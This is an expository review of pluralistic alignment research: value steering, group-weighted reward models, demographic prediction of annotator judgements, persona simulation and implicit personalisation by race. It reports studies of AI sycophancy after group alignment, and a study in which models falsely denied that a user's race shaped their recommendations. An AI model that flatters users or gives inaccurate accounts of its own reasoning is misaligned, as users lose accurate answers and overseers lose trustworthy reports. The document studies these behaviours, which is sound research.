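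To check whether the answer expresses the value strongly enough, Kim and colleagues collected about 10,000 texts for each value and had language models rank them. The Plackett–Luce formula, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings of more than two items, converted the rankings into scores from −10 to 10. A new answer gets its score from its rank among these texts. They preferred ranking to direct rating because different models rated the same text very differently. With direct ratings, scores from different models had opposite signs for 48% of texts, meaning the models disagreed about whether the text supported or opposed the value. Ranking reduced this to 29%, which is still high.

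In tests on ten models, the values could not each be adjusted freely and independently. Conformity barely changed in either direction. Models readily expressed more hedonism when told to, but it was hard to get them to express less. When the researchers set five values at once, the one with the strongest positive setting dominated, and negative settings mostly weakened a value without reversing it. For example, a model told to value universalism strongly and reject benevolence strongly ended up roughly neutral on benevolence.

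The same scores can describe demographic groups. Kim and colleagues used 5% of OpinionQA to estimate how strongly each of 22 groups held the values, then put those estimates in the prompt. The model predicted a group's most common answer with accuracy 2.3 to 4.5 percentage points higher than when the prompt only named the group, which suggests that the values add information beyond the group label. But the test counts only the most common answer, so it can't show whether the model captures disagreement within the group.

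### Missing groups and arbitrary divisions

Changing the weights on a fixed list of groups or values cannot make up for one that is missing. Suppose a fifth of residents want to keep current car access, but the general model in Modular Pluralism gives that position at most 5% whichever community model it draws on. A weighted average of those estimates can't exceed 5%, whatever the weights. Similarly, if a long and a short answer about a necklace are equally helpful and equally harmless, a reward built from those two values scores them equally at every setting, so a reader who wants brevity can't get it by changing the weights. Modular Pluralism can fill a gap with a new community model, but only after someone has noticed the gap and found enough text from the community to train on.

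The estimate also depends on how the list divides people. Suppose 80% of religious people and 20% of secular people support a policy. If the two groups have equal weight, the estimated support is 50%. If the developers split religious people into Catholics and Protestants, both with 80% support, and weight all three groups equally, the estimate rises to 60%, although no one's opinion has changed. Demographic Pluralism has this weakness because it uses a language model to choose the dividing attributes separately for each question and country, and it got its best results with equal weights.

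Weighting groups by population prevents a group from gaining influence when it is split in two, because the new groups share its original weight. But a group that makes up 1% of the population then has almost no influence. Under the max–min rule, splitting a group into identical halves doesn't change the result, but separating people with different preferences can, because it may create a new worst-off group.

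Dividing broad groups more finely could reduce the disagreement within them, but it leaves too few people in each group, as in the preference datasets. Four age bands, two genders, three levels of education and five religions produce 120 combinations, so a survey of 1,200 people has an average of ten in each. Demographic Pluralism avoids this shortage by generating its perspectives with a language model, but those perspectives then depend on assumptions about each group built into the model.

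### People who belong to several groups

A 30-year-old mother who works from home belongs to at least three groups, which may prefer different answers. Treating every combination of memberships as a separate group makes the shortage of data worse, because K overlapping groups can create up to 2^K combinations, or 1,024 for ten groups.

Brodkey and colleagues designed Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback, an algorithm for overlapping groups. It keeps one mix of answers for each group. For each person, it blends the mixes of all the groups that person belongs to, has the person compare two answers, and uses the comparison to update each of those groups' mixes. The final system averages the blends from all rounds of training, and a new user's group memberships determine which blend they get.

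With enough comparisons, every group's distortion, measured against its own best fixed mix of answers, is no higher than the best possible guarantee for a whole population. Adding groups only slightly increases the data needed, but smaller groups require more data. The main part of a group's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so reaching the same accuracy for a group a quarter of the size takes about four times as many comparisons across the whole population.

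The guarantee is much stronger when members of a group agree. If they share a favourite answer and the system is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. If group membership provides no information about preferences, no method can guarantee any group a distortion below the ordinary bound.

The researchers' experiments with coffee ratings and simulated readers show how much the groups contributed. The table gives the average distortion for the group that did worst. "Without groups" means that the same algorithm treated everyone as one group.

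| | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| New algorithm without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| New algorithm with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Almost all of the improvement came from knowing people's groups, since without that knowledge the algorithm did little better than Nash learning. The advantage persisted when simulated people chose less consistently. At β = 4, using groups reduced the figure from 1.23 to 1.09 for coffee and from 1.32 to 1.06 for the sky. These results are encouraging for fixed groups, but a developer who picks groups without evidence that the groups' tastes differ may gain much less. The system also needs users' group memberships during use as well as training.

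### Side effects of training on a group's opinions

Fitting a model to a group's opinions can change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (August 2026), Zhao, Xiao and colleagues looked for changes in sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. They used 13 American groups based on political leaning, gender, education, income or marital status. They produced 156 versions by adapting four models to each group in three ways: naming the group in the prompt, supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

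The training data came from OpinionQA. For each question, the group's most common answer counted as preferred and every other answer as rejected. Groups on the same axis received equal amounts of data. The researchers then measured how often a model chose the group's most common answer on new questions, and how much seven measures of sycophancy had changed from the original model.

After DPO, the models matched every group's opinions better, but the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups widened on all five axes, with clear evidence for politics, gender and marital status. Before training, the models matched Democrats better than Republicans, and that gap roughly doubled. They had also matched men slightly better than women, but the improvement for women was about three times as large, so the models matched women better after training.

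To measure social sycophancy, the researchers used Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so affirming the poster was unwarranted. None of the posts mentioned the group whose answers a model had been trained on. Training on Republicans' answers made all four base models affirm the posters less, while training on Democrats' answers made three of the four affirm them more. However, the models trained on Democrats' answers were also less likely to abandon a correct answer to a factual question when the user objected.

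Such changes partly cancel when averaged. Across all 156 versions, the average size of the changes was twice the net change. With only one combined score, 9 of the 52 models trained with DPO would have looked almost unchanged despite a large shift in at least one measure.

"Sycophancy" may be too strong a word for the social results. A model that has learned one group's views on family duty will judge a family quarrel differently, even if it is no more sycophantic. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this. They also trained each version only once and did not compare their groups with randomly formed ones. The study gives good evidence that adapting a model to a group has side effects worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether those effects come from demographic differences or from training on any one-sided set of opinions.

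The study's own categories show the drawbacks of fixing groups in advance. The political axis leaves out people who lean towards neither party, and divorced, separated and widowed people are combined into a single group. Within each group, the training data treat every minority opinion as a wrong answer, so a model meant to represent the group learns only its most common view.

### The case for fixed groups

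Outsiders can read a list of fixed groups and object to it, which is an advantage over an ordinary reward model. Anyone reading the Belgian example can see that Muslims with higher education are missing. A reward model trained on anonymous comparisons might give the same people just as little weight, and nobody could tell. Outsiders can also challenge explicit weights, and in Demographic Pluralism an operator can change them afterwards without rerunning the language model. MaxMin-RLHF is less transparent because its learned groups have no names, so someone has to work out whom they represent.

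Separating results by group can also reveal errors that cancel out in a total, and it can protect a minority. In a simulated test by Chakraborty and colleagues, a single reward model did worse than guessing for the smaller group. A developer who looked only at the overall accuracy of 57% would not have known why it was low. Groups protect a minority in this way only if someone decides that its results matter separately.

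Some of these benefits don't require a model to use a person's identity when it answers. Developers can ask test participants for their attributes, report results for each group and correct failures without collecting those attributes from users. Attributes are often poor predictors of what an individual wants, but this kind of audit needs only enough people in each group to show whether the group as a whole is badly served.

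## How well demographic data predicts individual preferences

Suppose two groups of equal size, A and B, judge the same answer. In group A, 60% of people like it, and in group B, 40% do. A system that isn't given a person's group can predict their judgment correctly only 50% of the time, because half of all the people like the answer. If it is given the group, it can predict that members of A like the answer and members of B don't, and it will be right 60% of the time.

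Knowing someone's group improves predictions by a useful ten percentage points, but group membership explains very little of the disagreement. If liking the answer counts as 1 and not liking it as 0, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the whole population. Each group's average is 0.1 from the overall average, so the difference between the groups contributes 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total. The other 96% is disagreement among people who share the same recorded attributes. Two members of the same group agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two people from different groups.

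Studies that count only correct guesses can understate how well demographic attributes predict preferences. If 80% of group A and 60% of group B liked an answer, the best guess for everyone would be "likes it." Knowing a person's group would not make that guess more accurate, but it would improve an estimate of how likely they are to like the answer.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. In the first example, assuming that a particular member of group A likes the answer would be wrong four times in ten. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson and give an example from language technology. White annotators may be more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, but that does not make it true of every white annotator.

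*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) examines three datasets in which many people labelled the same items. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in their labels. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and pairs of annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than pairs from different groups.

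Several attributes together can explain more of the variation in people's preferences than a single attribute can, but usually not much more. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites Hu and Collier's finding that all the recorded attributes of annotators together usually explain less than 10% of the variance in their labels. It also cites Hwang and colleagues, who found that people with the same basic demographics agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's κ of around 0.5.

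### Adding groups to a record of individual ratings

Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) tested whether demographic information helps a model predict individual annotators' ratings. In their data, 5,002 Americans made 111,780 judgements of whether comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan were toxic. The basic model had a shared part that processed the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's ratings. A second version added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, between the shared part and the individual layers.

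Extra layers can improve a model simply by giving it more adjustable numbers, so the researchers built a third version that kept the same group layers and group sizes but assigned annotators to the groups at random. They measured performance with macro-averaged F1, a score out of 100 that gives the toxic and non-toxic labels equal weight.

| | No group layers | Real groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
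| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| People aged 18 to 24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |

The real groups did no better than the random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation.

All three versions had already learned from about 22 of each annotator's own ratings, so the experiment shows that a group label adds little to a record of someone's past judgements. It did not test whether the label helps when a system knows nothing else about a person. The researchers also tested only one attribute at a time, and they point out that being a man may mean something different depending on a person's education.

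### Known annotators and new ones

A larger study by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), *Beyond Demographics*, addressed both gaps by combining four attributes (age, gender, race and education) and testing predictions for people the model had not been trained on. The data came from five tasks, in which 2,614 annotators in the United States gave 147,297 ratings of 21,632 texts. They rated tweets for intimacy, Reddit comments for offensiveness, emails for politeness, chatbot conversations for safety, and tweets for positive or negative sentiment.

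The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave to a particular text. They used the same kind of design as a reward model, with a layer on top of the language model that turns its output into a rating. Four versions received different information:

- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's four attributes
- the text and an identification number for the annotator
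- the text, the attributes and the number

They then divided the data into training and test sets in two ways. An instance split tests the model on new texts, after training it on other ratings by the same annotators. An annotator split tests the model on annotators whose ratings were all left out of training, though it may have been trained on the same texts.

With the instance split, adding attributes improved the predictions on all five tasks. The identification number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to the number made no substantial difference. With the annotator split, the benefit of the attributes almost disappeared. This suggests that the model had learned little about how age, gender, race and education affect people's judgements. If it had learned how, say, older women tend to rate emails, its predictions should also have improved for older women who were not in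 its training data.

A rare combination of attributes can identify a single annotator. Among the 261 annotators in the intimacy data, 16 were white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree. If she gives most tweets a low rating, the model learns during training to associate her combination of attributes with low ratings, and it then predicts her other ratings well. But her habit may be no help in predicting the ratings of another person with the same attributes.

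To check this explanation, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators whose combination of attributes was unique in the test set with annotators who had the most common combinations. Attributes improved predictions most for annotators with unique combinations, and didn't improve them consistently or substantially for those with common ones.

The researchers acknowledge that people with rare combinations of attributes might instead have had distinctive experiences that shape their judgements. The annotator split cannot rule this out, because it leaves the model few or no examples from other people with the same combination. But such experiences would not explain why attributes failed to help with common combinations, for which the model had the most examples.

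Identification numbers greatly improved the model's predictions for known annotators. This would not have happened if people with the same attributes disagreed only because they were careless. The numbers also helped the model estimate the spread of ratings for each text. On four of the five tasks, the version with identification numbers was almost as accurate for texts that divided annotators as for texts on which they mostly agreed.

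Some studies have reached different conclusions. Orlikowski and colleagues mention work by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic attributes improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' ID numbers made them worse than using the text alone. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) reports that combinations of attributes, unlike single attributes, substantially help explain how annotators differ. This is a fair objection to the 2023 experiment but a weaker one to the 2025 experiment, which also used combinations. More detailed combinations are more likely to identify one person, so an improvement is good evidence about demographics only if it holds for annotators absent from the training data.

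All the annotators in the 2025 study were in the United States, so it could not test differences between countries. Nearly all its results come from one model, although a smaller check with Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. Rating the politeness of an email, as its annotators did, also differs from choosing between two chatbot answers.

### Describing a person in the prompt

A developer can condition a model on demographic data without further training by describing a person in the prompt and asking how that person would respond. This technique, called demographic prompting, drew wide interest in 2023, after Argyle and colleagues used GPT-3 to simulate groups of survey respondents and suggested that social scientists could try out surveys on a model first. Other researchers soon warned that such prompts bring out stereotypes.

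In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) ran what was then the largest test, with 17 models and seven datasets on toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and political stance. A typical prompt asked how a white, liberal woman aged 25 to 34 with a master's degree would rate the toxicity of a comment. For two datasets, the researchers knew the annotators' real attributes and could check the predictions against each person's own rating. The table gives the accuracy of the two best models, which chose from five possible ratings.

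| | Toxicity, no attributes | Toxicity, with attributes | Sentiment, no attributes | Sentiment, with attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | 43% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| OPT-IML (30 billion parameters) | 42% | 45% | 28% | 32% |

Attributes helped in all four cases, but by no more than four percentage points, and the models were still wrong more than half the time.

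Attributes changed the models' predictions far more than they improved them. In the most extreme cases, adding attributes to the prompt changed over 80% of a small model's predictions. Models whose predictions changed more did not become more accurate, and no text's prediction changed in every model. Paraphrasing the instruction while keeping the same attributes also changed up to 35% of OPT-IML's predictions.

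An improvement in accuracy from adding demographic profiles does not prove that a model has captured the people described. Beck and colleagues had no information about the annotators of five of their datasets, so they used profiles from a different dataset and took a majority vote over the resulting predictions. OPT-IML's accuracy on one toxicity dataset rose from 58% to 64%, even though the profiles belonged to people who had never rated those comments. Some of the benefit may come from asking the same question in several ways and combining the answers.

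### Trying every combination of attributes

Most studies compared a prompt without demographic attributes to one with a single attribute or the full set. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, July 2026) tested every combination. It used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on five tasks. The tasks' datasets recorded five to nine attributes, and nine attributes produce 511 combinations. For four tasks, it measured agreement between the model and the annotators with a version of Cohen's κ that penalises large differences in ratings more than small ones. For the fifth, naming the emotion in a description of an event, it used accuracy.

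They report that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and falls with the full set. The detailed results are less uniform. Of the 25 pairings of a model with a task, 11 gave the best result with one to three attributes, 12 with none and two with four or five. The full set was never the best choice, though it sometimes beat having no attributes. These are some of the larger gains and losses in κ:

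| Model and task | No attributes | Attributes added | With attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, toxicity | 0.276 | LGBTQ status, political affiliation | 0.323 |
| Qwen, toxicity | 0.157 | Age, LGBTQ status, importance of religion | 0.294 |
| Gemma, politeness | 0.372 | Occupation | 0.411 |
| Llama, politeness | 0.349 | Race | 0.252 |
| DeepSeek, politeness | 0.244 | Race | 0.101 |

The same attribute could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's. On the emotion task, adding age raised Mistral's accuracy from 48% to 61% but lowered Gemma's from 73% to 69%.

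Adding attributes to the prompt also changed the task. Without them, the model had to rate the text. With them, it had to say how a person with those attributes would rate it. Llama's agreement on politeness fell to between 0.237 and 0.282 whichever single attribute the prompt mentioned, so much of the drop attributed to race may have come from asking the model to imagine someone else.

The curve also falls at the end partly because the researchers plotted the best result for each number of attributes. Eight attributes give 56 possible sets of three but only one set of eight, so sets of three have many more chances to score well by luck. Still, many of the losses from using the full set were large and statistically significant. Irrelevant detail is a plausible cause, since Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a person's name or favourite colour reduced performance by up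 to 30 percentage points on tasks with objectively correct answers.

It is hard to tell in advance which attributes will help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the strength of an attribute's relationship to the human ratings did not significantly predict how well a model did with that attribute in any of the 25 pairings. They propose that an attribute helps when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways. This explanation is tentative, because it rests on correlations across as few as five attributes and because a model given a person's gender should in principle be able to account for words that affect men and women differently.

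The models in both prompting studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may use attributes better, but they cannot extract information that the attributes do not contain. If 60% of a group like an answer and the data does not distinguish its members further, no model can predict their individual choices with more than 60% accuracy.

### Training on one group's feedback

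Even if demographic attributes predict little about one person's preferences, the choice of whose feedback to use can change a model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers that a model without safety training gave to gender-related prompts, and rated each answer on toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings.

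The odds of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower for men than for women (odds ratio 0.821). This does not mean that men rated the answers 18% less toxic, which is the wording in the study's summary. If half of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of comparable men would. A gap of that size is real but explains only about 0.2% of the variance. The largest reported difference in emotional awareness was between Black and white participants, with an odds ratio of 1.44. At that ratio, if 50% of white participants agreed, about 59% of Black participants would.

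The researchers then used DPO to train models on ratings from one group at a time, with equal amounts of data from the groups they compared. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results:

| Feedback compared | Quality scored | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's rather than men's | Toxicity | 0.035 lower |
| Liberals' rather than conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 0.049 higher |
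| White rather than Black participants' | Emotional awareness | 0.046 higher |

The researchers describe these as differences of about three to five percentage points. They are small compared with the effect of training on everybody's toxicity ratings, which reduced toxicity by 0.242. How disagreement was handled also mattered more than gender did. Replacing the separate ratings of each answer with the majority's rating cut the reduction to 0.158. Some of that loss could come from having fewer training examples, but averaging each answer's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. Averaging keeps some information about dissent that is lost in a majority vote.

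People within each group often disagreed. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.38 among both women and men, and across groups it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A model trained on women's feedback has therefore learned from people who often contradicted one another.

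The experiment is good evidence that changing who gives feedback can shift a model's average behaviour, but weaker evidence that demographics caused the shift. All seven models were trained on ratings from the same people, so repeating the training does not show whether another sample of women and men would produce the same difference. The study also did not compare its groups with randomly formed ones. The description "more emotionally aware" is based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, which may match some groups' standards better than others'.

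### When attributes predict well

Demographic attributes are more informative when the groups' answers differ widely. On one GlobalOpinionQA question, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians put the economy before democracy. In a sample with equal numbers from each country, always guessing "the economy" would be right 62% of the time, while guessing each country's majority answer would be right 71% of the time. Nationality would explain about 19% of the variance. Most studies of annotators cannot detect differences like this because they compare people within one country.

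Attributes also tend to matter more when a text is about the group in question. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues in which people from some groups, including LGBTQ people, found attacks on their own group more toxic than others did. The 2023 experiment used a broad mixture of toxic comments, and the researchers who ran it expect that group information would help more with comments about the groups. The results of Kamruzzaman and colleagues are consistent with this. On toxicity, the task where attributes helped most often, LGBTQ status was part of the best combination for three of the five models.

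How much people disagree may also matter. Fröhling and colleagues argue that attributes should help most with survey questions that divide people. Where nearly everyone gives the same answer, a model's usual answer is already close to the majority's, and a description of a person can only make it less accurate. Earlier studies of text annotation found the opposite, with better results where annotators agreed. Both findings can be right if they measure different things, because predictions are easiest where people agree, but extra information can improve them most where people disagree.

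### Groups are easier to predict than people

Groups can differ clearly on average even when demographic data predicts individual judgements poorly, because individual differences largely cancel out in an average. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* separates each judgement into an expected part, which demographic attributes may help to estimate, and a residual that they cannot explain. Averaging the judgements of n people in each group reduces the variance of the residual part in proportion to 1/n but does not change the difference between the groups' expected judgements.

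In the example of groups A and B, if one person is chosen at random from each group, there is a 36% chance that only the person from A likes the answer, a 16% chance that only the person from B does, and a 48% chance that they agree. If 100 people are chosen from each group, the sample from A will almost always (more than 99% of the time) contain more people who like the answer than the sample from B. A survey can therefore show with high confidence that the groups differ, even though guessing a member's preference from their group is wrong 40% of the time.

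*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* reports that the benefit of giving models demographic information was hard to see in predictions for individuals but clear in predictions for groups and whole populations. Demographic attributes are therefore better suited to distributional pluralism than to personalisation.

For a new user, a group average may be the only information available, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that it can serve as a starting estimate. If a system gives each group the answer its majority prefers, 60% of users in the example get the answer they want, compared with 50% if everyone gets the same answer. The other 40% get an answer they don't want because of their group. More demographic data of the same kind won't identify these users, but a few of their past choices might.

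## What models do with a user's stated or inferred identity

A language model can use identity in two ways. A researcher might ask it to speak as a member of a group, such as by writing what a person with impaired vision thinks about immigration. Or a user with impaired vision might ask about immigration, and the model might change its answer because of what the user has told it or what it has guessed about them. A group average is at least the right kind of information for the first use, but the second concerns one person, whose views may differ from the average.

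### Speaking as a member of a group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares models' answers with those of 3,200 people in the United States. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, race and gender together, age or disability. Some people answered as members of a group, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. The models received instructions such as "Speak from the perspective of an Asian person living in America" and gave 100 answers for each identity and question. The questions were about what life is like for the group, the speaker's views on political issues, or whether a message is toxic.

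Two of the four models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, came from OpenAI. The other two, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored and Llama-2-Chat, were open models with 7 billion parameters each. The researchers ran all four in July and August 2023, and newer models have since replaced them.

A model misportrays a group when its imitation of members resembles outsiders' imitations more than what members say themselves. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training text, in which writers rarely mention their identity. A person with impaired vision who writes about immigration usually doesn't mention their eyesight, so the model can't link the opinion to the group. The phrase "person with impaired vision" appears mainly in text about such people, which outsiders are at least as likely to have written as members are. When asked to respond as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 discussed immigration in terms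 of "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

The researchers tested four models with six measures of similarity, which gave 24 comparisons for the question about the group's life and 48 for the two political questions. On the question about the group's life, the models were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the counts out of 48 were 32 for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 27 for Generation Z, 26 for women and only 15 for White people. These counts overstate the independent evidence because the six measures were all applied to the same texts.

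The pattern fits the proposed cause. White Americans seldom mention their own race, though others do, and others often discuss non-binary people and people with impaired vision. In the annotation tasks, such as judging toxicity, naming an identity made little difference to the answers, and there was no misportrayal.

Flattening means that a model's answers for a group vary less than the answers of the group's members. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question, by nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a multiple-choice question, the two GPT models tended to cover only three of the five positions on the scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, as if all non-binary people used "they", though one participant used both "he" and "they".

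Wang and colleagues blame flattening on likelihood training, which rewards a model for giving high probability to the text that comes next. They argue that this favours common answers and does little to encourage the whole range of acceptable ones. This explanation is incomplete, because likelihood training favours keeping a minority view, provided the model can tell which texts come from the group. If 70% of a group's texts express one view and 30% another, a model that predicts those proportions has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that predicts 95% and 5% has a penalty of 0.93. Later training on human preferences can remove the minority view, as in the necklace example, and the researchers suspect this happened in the GPT models. The study can't separate the two causes because none of the four models it tested was a base model.

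Two changes to the method partly helped. Because authors' names often appear beside their writing, the researchers replaced "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre. This usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups said, except for Llama-2's answers for Black men. Names helped less for White men and women. Raising GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4 made its wording as varied as people's, but it also made the text incoherent, and the meaning still varied less than in people's answers.

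A designer who only wants varied reactions to a product may not need demographic identities, because random personal descriptions, personality types or even star signs produced at least as much variety.

### Newer models in the same role

Wang and colleagues expected newer models trained in the same way to have the same problems. Tests from 2026 support this prediction for flattening, but they compare models with survey data rather than with outsiders' imitations of a group.

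In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama models answer survey questions as people with given attributes. The models' answers depended far more on identity than real people's answers do. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in a model's simulated answers. The larger models exaggerated the effect of identity at least as much as the smallest did.

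Flattening, or reducing the variation within groups, can by itself exaggerate how much identity explains. Suppose differences between groups contribute 0.01 to the variance of a rating and differences within groups contribute 0.24, so that identity explains 4% of the variance. If a model reproduces each group's average correctly but reduces the variance within groups to 0.01, identity explains 50% of the variance in its ratings. Chen and colleagues found that models also widened the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four.

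Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the profiles of 1,000 respondents to the World Values Survey and compared the models' answers to 55 questions with each respondent's own in *Alignment by Stereotyping*. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 81% of the simulated respondents were closer to their group's typical answers than the real person was. Another real member of the group would be closer about 50% of the time. The profiles made GPT-5.1 slightly more accurate, raising the average correlation with a person's answers from 0.584 to 0.613.

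"Stereotyping" may be too harsh a word for this, since an answer near the group's centre is a sensible guess when a profile is all the information available. However, a profile made one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, less accurate while still drawing 69% of its simulated respondents towards the centre. Replacing the profile with a simulated conversation about careers or investments reduced that share from 81% to 32% for GPT-5.1, but its answers then matched individuals slightly worse than when it had no information about them.

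Some tests find that identity has only a weak effect. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a simulated respondent's entire identity changed one model's answers by less than 2% of their error, and did not reliably move them towards the new group's real opinions. Race had the weakest effect. By contrast, in *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), an audit of AI companions, race changed how GPT-5-nano, Ministral and Qwen portrayed a companion. The models differed most over White characters, but all three associated Asian identity with submissiveness.

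### Recommendations that change with a user's race

The second operation often happens without any instruction. In implicit personalisation, a model changes its answers because of traits it has inferred about the user. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied this alongside adaptation to a stated race in *Stereotype or Personalization?*. They sent about 120,000 constructed requests for university or neighbourhood recommendations to seven models, all since superseded, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In some requests, the user stated their race. In others, the user mentioned something associated with a race, such as a sport, or wrote in a dialect. The rest gave no sign of race.

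The researchers used official statistics to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places. Stating the user's race raised this share considerably for Black, Hispanic and Asian users. Mentioning interests associated with that race raised it less but consistently, while dialect had little or no effect. Recommendations for White users hardly changed, because the models' default suggestions were already similar to the ones they gave White users.

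They then asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. These are GPT-4o's results for neighbourhoods:

| User's race | No sign of race | Model denied using race | Model acknowledged using race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 39.2% | 39.3% | – |
| Black | 12.5% | 15.9% | 35.6% |
| Hispanic | 35.2% | 38.3% | 49.0% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 11.9% | 18.5% |

If the denials were accurate, the second and third columns would match. For every model, they differed significantly for users who weren't White, so race had a real influence despite the denials. The largest shifts were mostly acknowledged, because the models usually disclosed using race when the user had stated it. When users only hinted at their race, the models disclosed its influence at most 7.7% of the time. A false denial isn't necessarily meant to deceive, because a model's account of its own reasoning is often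 wrong.

### The same request from two users

A student asking which universities to consider may say they are Black and ask the model to take that into account, or may only mention volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. In an example by Kantharuban and colleagues, a model recommended historically Black colleges and universities, which were founded to educate Black Americans, both to a student who stated their race and to one who mentioned such volunteering.

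This is a useful adaptation for the first student, who supplied the fact and asked the model to use it, but a stereotype for the second. Volunteers can be of any race, and a Black volunteer may have no interest in attending such a university. Because the two lists could be identical, telling a useful adaptation from a stereotype requires knowing what the user disclosed and wanted.

Some inferences are useful even when the user doesn't ask for them. If a user who writes about playground games asks for five films, it is sensible to choose films suitable for a child, in case the user is one. But a model that recommends films about Black characters because a user mentioned Kwanzaa, an African American celebration, is assuming a taste the user hasn't expressed.

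### Inferring identity from food and hobbies

Because real conversations mix many clues about a user's identity, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) constructed 14,000 conversations for *Reading Between the Prompts* and controlled every user message. The simulated user first stated an age, gender, race or social class, or gave no such information. Six rounds followed about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that were either neutral or stereotypical of a group, such as miso soup for Asian people. The replies came from three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, which newer versions have since replaced.

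Asking the models "What is my race?" revealed almost nothing, as they named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. The researchers therefore also used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. For each group k, the probe learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and calculates a score from the activations h:

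score(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results. The probe predicts the group with the highest score. The researchers trained it on opening messages in which users either stated their identity or said nothing about it, and "no information" was one of the possible answers.

After six rounds of stereotypically Asian interests, the probe classified Gemma's user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% after neutral rounds. For Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. The inference sometimes affected the answers. When asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

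Stereotypes could also outweigh what users said about their own identity. When White users discussed interests associated with another race, or non-binary users discussed interests associated with men or women, Gemma's probe favoured the stereotyped group over the stated one. Llama's probe gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations. The effect on visible answers was weaker. Only Gemma consistently mentioned the stereotyped group more often. This happened only for gender, in an additional 8% to 26% of answers.

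To counter the effect, Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of the probe's weights for the stated group to the activations:

new h = h + N × w(k)

This raises the group's score by N times the sum of its squared weights. With a suitable N, the model's most probable completion of a sentence about the user's identity was the stated group in more than 77% of conversations, and in every conversation for many groups. When N was too large, the model answered with only the group's name. Steering towards "no information" failed to stop the model from inferring an identity for users who had stated none, and its answers mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

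Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) tested whether five open models do, with 50 sets of matched conversations that all ended in the same request for five films. Clues suggesting a Black user or a child changed every model's recommendations, while clues suggesting a White user changed none. They then weakened the activation direction associated with race. In Qwen3-8B, this lowered the share of films with racial associations by up to 13 percentage points, while altering a random direction had almost no effect.

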